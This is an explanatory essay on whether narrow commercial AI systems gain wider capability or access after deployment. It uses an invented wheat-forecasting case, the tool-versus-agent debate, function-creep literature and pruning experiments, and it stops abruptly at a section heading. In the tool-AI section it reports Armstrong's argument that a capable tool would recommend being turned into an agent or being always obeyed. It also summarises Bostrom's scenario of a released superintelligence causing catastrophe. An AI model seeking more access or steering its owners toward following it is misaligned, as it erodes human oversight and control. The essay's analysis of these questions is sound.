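# Whether an AI built for a narrow commercial purpose gains wider capabilities or access once deployed

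## What makes an AI system narrow, and in what ways can it widen?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data how to do a task, while ordinary programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Companies often buy AI systems for limited jobs, such as spotting fraudulent card payments, transcribing speech, forecasting demand or answering customers' questions. Such systems are called narrow, in contrast to general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. The difference matters to buyers, who want to know what they are installing, and to regulators, who may approve a system for one stated use.

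A narrow system can widen in at least two ways. It may turn out to be able to do things its buyer never asked for, or its owner may connect it to more data, accounts and machines than the original job needed, while its abilities stay the same.

At least two organisations usually influence how narrow an AI system is and whether it widens. The European Union's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes the "provider" (here called the developer), which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority. The developer states an intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The deployer grants the system its access, so much of what later happens to the system depends on decisions the developer never sees.

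### Training, marketing and permissions

A narrow AI system is one that somebody built, sold or permitted for one job or a small set of jobs. A product can be narrow in one of these three ways and broad in another.

A system is narrow in the training sense when its developer trained it to do one task or a small family of tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, Aguirre (2025) gives image recognition and chess as examples, and adds that such a system needs retraining to take on anything new. A top chess program may play moves no person could have predicted, but it generally won't do anything except play chess.

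A large model can still be narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test under which a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with ten times that much computation, but only to simulate weather, is not general-purpose. Neither is a speech transcriber trained with as much computation as the weather model if transcribing is all it can do well, even though it passes the rough test. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives it so wide a range of capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the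 AI Act means.

A system is narrow in the marketing sense if a company sells it for one job. A telephone company's billing assistant, for example, may be a general-purpose language model with a page of instructions to discuss only bills. The model can still translate Portuguese or write a short program, and the instructions only make it less likely to do so. Under the EU AI Act, a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks counts as general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

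A system is narrow in the permission sense when its deployer has connected it to very little. The same billing model might only be able to read one customer's account at a time, or it might be able to issue refunds to every customer.

A system can also have narrow training but wide permissions. For example, a factory might train a camera system only to spot cracked castings but let it stop every production line. So a listener learns little from hearing that a system is narrow unless the speaker says in which sense.

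### The dispute over the word

Kriuk's independently published monograph, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), rejects the usual definition of narrow AI by task. A modern language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code, so calling it narrow because it "only does language" makes the term meaningless. Kriuk's test is how a system adapts when a change in its setting requires different behaviour. The system is narrow if a person adjusts it from outside, and less narrow to the extent that it adjusts itself. By that test most foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt into products) are narrow, because people write the prompts, do the further training and build the document searches that fit them to each new use. The test treats capability and narrowness as separate scales, so a very capable system can be very narrow.

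Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AI systems could not repurpose themselves for new tasks without a lot of work from human researchers. He distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills.

Aguirre argues that training a language model to predict words produces a surprisingly general system, because predicting text well requires so many different abilities. He therefore finds it misleading to call these models narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that their training sets a single task. Later training, in which people reward good answers on all sorts of jobs, makes the models broader still.

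The two writers disagree largely about words, and could agree on every fact about a given model. Their choice of definition still matters, because Kriuk's partly determines whether narrow systems can widen. Under it, a system that people extend stays narrow however much they add, and one that extends itself was never fully narrow. The definition is also hard to apply to current models. Kriuk elsewhere counts in-context learning (a model adjusting to material in its prompt, with no retraining) as a way for a system to reconfigure itself, so whether a foundation model counts as narrow seems to depend on whether a person or the model fetched the material.

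Aguirre's category also has unclear boundaries. His table of AI types lists MuZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, as general-purpose, while the Commission excludes models trained only for chess or video games from its category. The training sense is still more useful for asking what a system can do. Kriuk's habit of asking who made the change seems worth keeping.

### Capability, access, autonomy and reach

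Capability is what a system could do if someone asked it to and equipped it. Access is the data, accounts, software and machines to which it has a connection. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper of January 2024 from the research organisation Apollo Research, draw a similar line with some care. They call the resources and opportunities open to a system its affordances (an internet connection, for instance) and sort capabilities by how far they depend on them:

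- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to get more. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find a calculator.

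A model with no internet connection may therefore be capable of browsing the web in the absolute sense but not in the contextual sense. Connecting it to the internet does not change its absolute capabilities.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system has gained capability or access. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model with no skill at hacking may show some once its instructions include the documentation for hacking software. By the definitions above, this is a gain in access, because the model could already use a manual if somebody supplied one. But a tester who examined the model without the documentation would have missed its potential for hacking.

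Definitions of capability also differ on reliability. The glossary of *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) restricts capabilities to what a model can reliably do, given specified inputs and conditions. A model that reconciles an invoice correctly one time in ten has the capability in Apollo's absolute sense but lacks it under the glossary's definition. The stricter definition suits a company deciding what to automate, but a company worried about what might go wrong may need the broader one, because an ability that works one time in ten may be enough to cause harm.

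Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) stresses that autonomy depends on how people configure a system, not on its tools. The voice assistants Siri and Alexa check with the user at most steps, while users can set Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to carry out many steps from a single prompt. Reach, the combination of access and autonomy, is what a system can affect in practice.

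An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines in pursuit of a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools, which are functions the model can call. Perception tools let an agent read something, such as a database or a list of concert tickets, while action tools let it change something, for example by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Some tools are much broader than others. One that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency allows few actions, while one that controls a web browser allows most of what a person could do there. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software. Stein collected about 177,000 public MCP tools.

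"Tool AI" means a system that only gives information and leaves every action to a person, which is nearly the opposite of an AI with tools. Researchers dispute whether such systems would stay that way. Function creep, a term from privacy, is the gradual use of a system beyond its original purpose. Least privilege, a term from computer security, is the rule that a system gets only the access its present task needs.

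### An invented case: the wheat forecaster

Suppose a grain trading firm pays for a model that forecasts each district's wheat harvest from satellite images and sends its analysts a weekly table of expected tonnages. The developer could have trained a network only on images and past harvests, or taken a general-purpose model that accepts images and instructed it to forecast wheat. The analysts might not be able to tell which kind of model they have.

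Some months later the firm adds forty traders to the mailing list. The system's capability and autonomy have not changed, and its access has grown by forty mailboxes at most. Sharkey and colleagues would count even this as a widening, since they include the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances. They have a point, because if the system gets a number wrong, forty more people may now trade on it.

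Next the firm lets the system place orders for wheat. This greatly widens its access, because it now has an action tool connected to a brokerage account. Its autonomy barely changes if a trader must approve each order, but rises a lot if the system may buy up to some limit without approval. Whether its capability changes depends on how it was built. The general-purpose model could probably have drafted a sensible order on its first day, and lacked only the connection. The wheat-only network still produces only tonnages, so an engineer has to write a rule that turns them into orders, which lets the product do more without changing the network.

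Then a satellite operator connects the forecaster to its ordering system, so that it can request new images when cloud hides a district. Requesting an image is an action, not just perception, because it spends money and may take a slot on the satellite from another customer. The forecaster now has more access, and more autonomy if nobody approves its requests. Its capabilities change only if the developer retrains the model on the new images, and even then it would probably just get better at forecasting wheat.

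### Three routes to wider reach

In each of these steps, somebody decided to give the forecaster something. Such a grant is the simplest way for a system to widen. Whether or not the decision was good, the firm could say who made it and when.

Reach can also grow through latent ability, when someone starts using the underlying model for things it could already do but its job didn't require. For example, a trader might reply to the Monday table with a question about freight rates and get a useful answer, even though nobody has retrained the model or connected it to anything new. If the forecaster can write to a shared folder because its table goes there, it might also reorganise the firm's other spreadsheets in that folder on request, a use that the person who granted the access didn't have in mind. This can happen only with the general-purpose build, because the wheat-only network has no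 other abilities to use.

The remaining route is unplanned access, in which the system obtains a connection that nobody decided to give it. Stein explains that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, but also through a browser tool with the login details or a code-execution tool with the right access tokens. Similarly, someone who gives the forecaster a browser to check the weather may also have given it access to the satellite operator's ordering page, if a colleague left the account logged in. This case is hard to separate from a grant, since a person did hand over the browser. A workable test is whether the firm can name anyone who decided that the system should have that particular access.

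### Two claims that evidence could count against

The claim that narrow AI tends to widen is too vague to test because it combines two claims, one about capability and one about access, and either could be true without the other.

The capability claim is that training an AI for a narrow commercial job gives it broad ability that it lacked before. A model that improved at unrelated tasks after training on wheat forecasting would support the claim. Careful tests that found no such gains would count against it, as would finding that whenever a narrow product showed broad ability, the general-purpose model underneath already had it. Excellent wheat forecasts would not be evidence either way, for the reason Chollet gives about chess. A person who plays well has shown a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a machine can play equally well without that ability.

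The access claim is that, after deployment, systems with one stated job gain connections to more data, accounts and machines than the job needs, or start to act with fewer approvals, whether or not anyone decided they should. Testing this means following the same systems over time, because a rise in the number of agents with action tools could come from new agents that had wide permissions from the start. The claim would be weaker if permissions stayed the same for years, if deployers regularly took access away, or if added access only kept pace with a job the firm had openly enlarged.

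## Why would anyone give a narrow system more reach?

When a system gains access after deployment, the simplest explanation is that somebody expected to benefit. The main arguments about those benefits come from a debate that began in 2011 over whether people could safely keep a hypothetical machine, far more intelligent than themselves, as a tool that only gives information. Much of what the participants wrote applies equally to a narrow system such as a wheat forecaster.

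### The proposal to keep AI as a tool

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who worried about AI causing human extinction, discussed the question by phone and email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky's model of a safe AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He sketched the equivalent for a superhuman planner in a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it against what the user wants, and ends with an instruction to report the highest-scoring action.

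In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that tools and agents differ in only one step. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky thought they could also do so in a very advanced AI, and he expected such an AI to work as a tool by default.

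Tallinn had already pointed out, though, that joining the steps would take only a trivial "master" program that kept asking the tool for the best action and then did it. Karnofsky replied that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though companies have since thought it worthwhile to build driverless taxis. He accepted that a master program would probably be trivial to add. He also agreed that competing groups would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people, but he didn't think this mattered much, because the first group to switch on a superhuman planner would probably win outright. A grain trader has to compete with its rivals every week, so this pressure probably matters much more for commercial systems than for the machine he had in mind.

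Karnofsky also described a way for a tool to gain autonomy. Some people had objected that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is an action. He answered that the tool could propose what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen those steps work as intended. This procedure is sensible, but it could also lead to a wheat-forecasting system buying satellite images without anyone's approval.

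Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself recommend being given more reach. If somebody asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner controls, the AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore include turning the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by having the owner consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

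This argument requires a planner that counts itself among its owner's assets and is free to propose any plan. A network that outputs only tonnages can't recommend anything. A general-purpose model might suggest that the firm give it the brokerage login, but a human consultant might ask for the same access. In the comments on the post, one defender of the argument conceded that it held in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised. Another commenter asked how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent through small changes that each looked sensible at the time. This worry is more realistic for commercial systems because it doesn't require a superhuman planner.

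### Gwern's reply and Amdahl's law

The pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, and gave two reasons, one about economics and one about learning.

The economic reason starts with customers, who want to be at their destination more than they want good driving directions. In one of Gwern's examples, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward). The project's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more recent version of the claim, that laboratories are trying to make AI act as an agent because their users want it and it makes business sense.

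Gwern's more exact point concerns speed. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is how many times faster the whole process becomes, p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The term 1 − p is the share of the original time that the improvement doesn't affect.

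In an invented example, the wheat forecaster needs 2 minutes of computing to produce a trade, an analyst spends 30 minutes reviewing it, and a clerk takes 8 minutes to enter the order. Doubling the computing speed gives p = 2/40 = 0.05 and s = 2, so S is about 1.03 and the total time falls from 40 minutes to 39. Removing the review gives p = 30/40 = 0.75 and makes p/s zero, so S is 4 and the total falls to 10 minutes.

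| Change to the process | Minutes per order | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1 |
| Double the computing speed | 39 | 1.03 |
| Review one order in ten | 13 on average | 3.1 |
| Remove the review | 10 | 4 |
| Remove the review and automate order entry | 2 | 20 |

The incentive to remove people also grows as the software improves. If the computing had once taken two hours, the whole process would have lasted 158 minutes, and removing the analyst's half-hour review would have made it only 1.2 times faster. The review takes just as long now, but its share of the total has risen from a fifth to three quarters. Once the review is gone, order entry takes up 8 of the remaining 10 minutes and becomes the obvious step to automate next.

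Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm alone can at most double the speed of those decisions. A firm might therefore replace the person with an AI that is faster but worse in other respects. Gwern finds it unsurprising that staff at the trading firm Knight Capital couldn't stop a fault before the losses mounted, since no firm of that kind could stay profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions.

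But Amdahl's law accounts only for time. Thirty minutes matter a lot to a firm trying to set a price before its rivals do, and hardly at all to one that sends its analysts a weekly table. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes the analyst catches, which are presumably why the firm pays for the review. And reviewing only one order in ten already saves 27 of the 30 minutes. So saving time is a good reason for a firm to cut back its review, but a much weaker reason to abolish it.

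Gwern argues that a person who reviews a system's output for mistakes adds less as the system improves, and may eventually do harm. The example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested, and by about 2007 human errors decided many games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who mainly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to check them. But chess has fixed rules, and the program has all the information it needs. The wheat forecaster may lack information that an analyst has, such as news of a strike at a port.

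The other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to examine and what to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned by predicting the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

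But most of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside a computer. They include choosing which part of an image to focus on, how long to keep calculating, and which examples to train on next. A developer can allow all of these in a system with no connection to the outside world, and AlphaGo needed no such connection to play against itself. The learning argument supports wider access only where the useful data come from acting on real things, such as ordering a new satellite image or adjusting the cooling in a data centre, so it gives the grain firm no reason to connect the forecaster to a brokerage account.

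Gwern also argues that Google Maps is no longer a tool, because commercial use has turned it into an agent, whatever its designers intended. Google presumably tests variations on its users to increase site traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the routes Maps suggests, which changes road traffic, and Google collects data on the result. Maps did not need direct control of cars for this to happen, because its effect on road traffic grew as more drivers followed its advice.

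### The firm's calculation and everybody else's

Time saved is only one part of the decision. A simple test for a deployer is to grant access if

G > pL

where G is the gain from the access, p is now the probability of a serious failure, and L is the loss that the deployer itself would suffer.

Suppose that letting the forecaster place orders would earn the firm $2 million a year but carry a 1% annual chance of a serious failure, which would cost the firm $50 million. These figures are also invented. The expected loss pL is $0.5 million a year, so the firm expects to be $1.5 million better off and grants the access. Now suppose that the same failure would cost other people $400 million, because farmers and millers would trade at false prices. Their expected loss is $4 million a year. The total expected loss is then $4.5 million against a gain of $2 million, which leaves society $2.5 million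 worse off. If the firm's profit came at other traders' expense, society's loss would be even larger.

The firm's calculation is correct, but it leaves out losses that the firm doesn't pay for. With these numbers, the firm gains from granting access whenever the chance of failure is below 4%, while society gains only if it is below about 0.44%. When the chance falls between those figures, good management won't stop the firm from granting access, but a law that made it pay for the whole loss would.

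The firm also has to estimate p, and experience is a poor guide to rare failures. With a true risk of 1% a year, the firm would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, and at 4% the chance would still be about 66%. Ten years without a failure therefore does little to show whether the firm made a good bet or a break-even one, although a manager may well take it as proof that the approvals were a waste of time.

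*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which people make a similar inference on a larger scale. AI spreads gradually into trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. There are some accidents, but they become rarer as engineers respond by making the systems smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A group of researchers then builds a general machine intelligence and tests it in a closed environment. The good test results, the record of the earlier systems and the money already invested all favour its release, which ends in catastrophe.

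In this story, AI gradually enters everyday use, but no narrow system gains wider access. The cars' navigation software remains navigation software, and its good record leads people to trust a different machine. A commercial deployer could make the same mistake of using a good record in one setting to predict behaviour in another where much more is at stake.

### How small grants add up

A firm could get every number right and still make the wrong decision if it applies its test to each connection separately, because it would miss how pairs of connections work together. The number of pairs among n connections is n(n − 1)/2, so five connections make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. Approving the twentieth connection therefore adds 19 new pairs, even though the firm reviews only one request.

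For example, letting the wheat forecaster read growers' emails about their crops seems harmless if it only produces a table. It may also be acceptable for it to place orders if it relies on satellite images. But with both connections, a grower could move the firm's trades by sending a false email. A manager who approved the mailbox in March and the brokerage account in June might never have considered the two together. Most pairs of connections are harmless, and few firms would examine all 190, so it may be easier to split the work among several systems that don't share connections.

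Function creep often happens in small steps. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each change looks minor, but together they alter what the system is for, and people who notice can fairly object that nobody debated it. Koops connects the idea to ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to undo, and to reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the technology they already have. Reverse adaptation would occur if a grain firm started trading every hour because its forecaster could produce hourly figures. The Dutch report *Function creep and privacy* also includes in its definition linking a system to others that serve a different purpose, which is close to expanding its access.

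In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that Koops treats function creep too much as an exception. Koops recommends that organisations regularly assess a system's functions and justify any change. Kornweitz replies that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal for them. For instance, a system that controls workers' entry to a site can also record their attendance or check whether they are wearing masks.

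Kornweitz's main case is harder to accept as function creep. The United Nations World Food Programme kept biometric data on people receiving aid, and it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence firm. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared retribution from a government that might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz counts the case as function creep because a merely possible use had real effects. The workers had good reason to be afraid, but nobody had given the system a new function or connection. If an imaginable use is enough, every system counts as a case of function creep, whatever the evidence.

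Descriptions of creep also risk making it sound automatic. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen describe a persistent belief that surveillance technologies spread through society by a logic of their own. They contrast this belief with work by Dahl and Sætnan, who argue that creep occurs partly because users are creative. On that account, somebody has to think of the new use and have a reason to want it.

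### Why access tends to stay

Granting access and removing it are different decisions, even when the same person makes both. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes an example from Swedish surveillance law. In the 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees in the late 1980s refused to extend the power to anyone else. After the attacks of September 2001 and the later bombings in London and Madrid, the government extended it, and cited the old law as evidence that the new law of 2007 was not a significant departure.

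At first the police and the security service could not direct the military's interception of internet cables. In 2013 they gained that right, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters in ongoing criminal investigations. The government removed this condition in 2019 because it found it impractical, and instead banned the use of the material in those investigations.

Naarttijärvi writes about legal powers, so this evidence applies to AI only by analogy, but a firm could easily expand an AI system's access in the same way. Each new connection becomes a precedent for the next, and any control that slows the system down starts to look like a fault.

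Removing access can also be harder than refusing it at the start. After a year without reviews, the grain firm may have moved its analysts to other work, and those who remain may be out of practice. To bring back the 30-minute review, it would have to hire and train people. Others may also depend on the system by then. Kornweitz points out that pausing a government system can hurt people who need it to issue their documents. The accidents prevented by removing access are also harder to notice than the benefits of keeping it, which appear in every week's results.

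None of this shows how often deployers withdraw access, and some certainly do. In 2019, Sweden moved the power to authorise requests for communications metadata from the police to prosecutors. The pressure to do so came from outside the police, in a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

### Arguments for leaving systems narrow

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that agents are useful and that companies will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. Barak thinks that training a very large model to make predictions from fixed data is the most effective known way to turn computation into intelligence. Agents would then be a specialised use of such models and would share the work with tools.

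Barak's example was GPT-3.5, and developers have since trained their models with much more reinforcement learning, which weakens his claim somewhat. Even if he is right, a product won't necessarily stay narrow. A large predictive model that already has most of the ability needed for a wider job lacks only the connections, which are easy to add. The specialisation Barak describes might make access easier to grant.

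In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single general agent. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. A company that wanted wheat forecasts, contract checks and shipping schedules would use three services, and none of them would need open-ended goals or access to all of the company's systems. Gwern lists the work as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. In a passage that appears in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that he assumes concerns about the danger from agents are important and isn't debating that.

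Bostrom had argued earlier, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, that nobody could write special-purpose software for every valuable task in a modern economy because the tasks are too varied and would change before the programmers had finished. Drexler's proposal avoids this problem if AI can develop new services quickly. A harder problem is that services have to be connected to work together. If a forecasting service sends its results to a trading service, which sends instructions to a payment service, each remains narrow, but the whole chain can move money because a photograph shows a cloud. Somebody therefore has to limit what the connected services can do together, in addition to bounding each one's task.

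In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy about as fast as organisations can change how they work, as electricity did. It takes time to turn better AI methods into useful products, and more time for hospitals or banks to adopt them, particularly where mistakes could hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to find poorly controlled AI too unreliable to be worth using, so much human work will consist of supervising AI. Their argument is strongest where the deployer bears the losses from failures. In the grain firm's case, most of the loss fell on other people, and the firm had a commercial reason to go ahead. Access could also widen steadily even if adoption is slow.

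Unreliability directly makes an agent less useful, which simple versions of Gwern's argument leave out. If an agent completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without error about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. An agent that corrects its mistakes will do better, but one that builds on them may do more damage than if it had left the job unfinished.

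This can reverse the earlier result about removing the analyst. Suppose the review catches every bad order, and each one that got through would take staff 10 hours to fix. The review takes 30 minutes per order, so it saves staff time overall if more than one order in twenty would otherwise go wrong. Below that rate, the firm saves staff time by dropping the review. A better model therefore strengthens the case for removing the analyst in two ways, by making the review a larger share of the total time and by leaving fewer errors to catch.

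### RAND's tool world and agent world

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, RAND, 2025) estimates the difference for a whole economy by comparing two deliberately extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI can replace both and can copy itself as needed. Sytsma assumes that people in Agent World have already worked out how to make such systems safe and faithful to human intentions, and that there are no major transition costs or policy constraints.

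The model belongs to a family in which researchers produce ideas and ideas raise productivity. Sytsma ran it many times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster at the median. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large, although the report elsewhere gives the ratio as three and as nearly four. A steady lead of 3.8 points would only about double an economy's relative size in twenty years, so the larger ratios probably reflect a minority of runs with explosive growth. In some runs, Agent World's economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger.

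Sytsma calls the general result unsurprising because the model assumes that human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. The study estimates how much agents would be worth if they could safely replace people, but doesn't test whether they can. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Agent World's advantage reached 25 percentage points or more when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, while partial use brought much smaller improvements.

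These figures do little to explain why the grain firm would connect its forecaster to a brokerage account, because no single company receives the difference in national income. They matter more to a government deciding whether to restrict agents. Sytsma estimates that giving up Agent World would make economic sense only if doing so brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. RAND lists Tallinn among the donors behind the work and states that donors have no influence on its findings.

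### What each side has to assume

Gwern's economic argument holds only if the human step takes a large share of the time or cost, customers will pay for the saving, and the extra errors cost the deployer less than it gains. It fails if a law, insurer or customer requires a person to stay involved. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain. This is easier to defend than the claim that every tool will become an agent.

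The argument that systems will stay bounded assumes that errors will remain expensive, that the deployer will bear enough of the expense to care, and that competitors will not gain a decisive lead by skipping the checks. Drexler's version also assumes that many bounded services will cost little more to build and coordinate than one broad agent, and that people will control the connections between those services.

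Most of these premises are about particular businesses, so both sides could be right about different firms. A firm that competes on speed and passes its losses to others has far more reason to remove approvals than one that works slowly and pays for its own mistakes. In either firm, a new connection is useful only if the system can use it or an engineer can add the missing ability.

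## Does building an AI for a narrow job give it broad ability?

The clearest evidence comes from systems trained on one kind of data, such as programs that predict protein shapes, forecast the weather or play chess. People have used these programs heavily for years without any well-known case of one gaining unrelated skills through use alone, and somebody would probably have noticed by now if that happened.

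Running a trained network normally leaves it unchanged. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and developers usually fix them before release. A weather model makes its millionth forecast with the same weights as its first. Some companies retrain their systems on new data, as a bank might for fraud detection, but they train for the same task each time, so the system mostly gets better at that task.

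The format of a model's inputs and outputs also limits its uses. A protein model takes in a sequence of amino acids and outputs the positions of atoms, so nobody can ask it about tax law, and it has no way to express an answer. A biologist might find a related use, such as entering two protein chains as if they were one to see how they fit together, but such uses stay close to the training data.

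Fixed weights alone don't keep a system narrow, because most language models have them too. Kriuk points out that a language model with 70 billion parameters can't become a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions), even for a problem that a decision tree would solve better. The language model is still broad, because people can put almost any task into words and its training text covered many of them. It had this breadth before deployment, though its owner may take months to discover it.

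### When a narrow skill needs broad training

A developer may need broad training to make a good narrow system, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that narrow training produces broad ability. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a parity puzzle. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

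In the puzzle, a few control bits at the start of each string select which of the remaining bits, called task bits, count towards the answer. The network has to give the parity of the selected bits, and it must learn from examples which task bits belong to which control bit.

A small version has two control bits, A and B, and four task bits, 1, 0, 1, 1. Control bit A selects the first two task bits, and B selects the last two.

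| Control bits switched on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

A network that can already solve A and B separately has a shortcut for the combined task. It can take its two answers, 1 and 0, and find their parity, which is 1.

The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit selected four task bits, so the combined task was to find the parity of 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task, and 27 of them learned the combined task within two billion examples. Most of those needed no more than 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. If that limit includes examples of every kind, as it seems to, the networks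 trained on the combined task alone saw five times as many examples of it as those trained on the mixture would see within the same limit.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, because the last bit is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged. The simple tasks split the search into four much smaller ones, each for four positions.

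Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four small parities in their first hidden layer and combined them in the second. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned much more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But these one-layer networks still did better than the networks trained on the combined task alone, so combining answers in a later layer can't be the only benefit of the mixture.

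The paper calls the puzzle "fairly contrived" and says it isn't clear whether real tasks show effects this strong. In many fields, developers can train a good specialised model on data from that field alone. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The "broad" training in the experiment also consisted of five versions of one puzzle, which is far less varied than the text used to train a language model.

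Still, the result suggests one reason why a company that wants an excellent contract checker might end up with a model that can also write recipes. The ability to write recipes would come from the broad training data, not from checking contracts.

### Cutting a broad model down

If broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer could train a broad model and then remove whatever the job doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting the parts of a network that seem to contribute least to the job. They usually then retrained the network briefly to repair the damage.

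The researchers took neural networks that had learned two puzzle tasks, each a combination of simpler ones, and pruned them to keep only one task. The unwanted skill often survived in part, and a little more training could bring some of it back. How much survived depended on the network's random starting values. When the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, and then pruned it, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

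In a more realistic test, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python code. They compared it with small models trained on Python from scratch, and with models made by distillation, in which a small model is trained to copy the output probabilities of a larger one. For a given model size and amount of data, the pruned model was substantially better at predicting Python text. Pruning also gave better results in a simpler test, recognising handwritten even digits. The comparisons leave out the cost of training the original broad model, which is reasonable for a company that can download one but not for a company that would have to build it.

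Deleting parts of the Llama model at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently has no separate group of Python neurons that a developer could keep while deleting the rest. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so a buyer couldn't assume that a smaller model had lost its French or its chemistry. The researchers also describe their pruning method as simple and the language-model results as tentative, since they hadn't tuned the training settings for each model.

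It is unclear how far developers could go in making narrow models by extracting skills from general ones. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the few that a job needs. If its ability comes from a single general method of solving problems, a narrow model of the same strength may be very hard to make.

### General-purpose models inside single-purpose products

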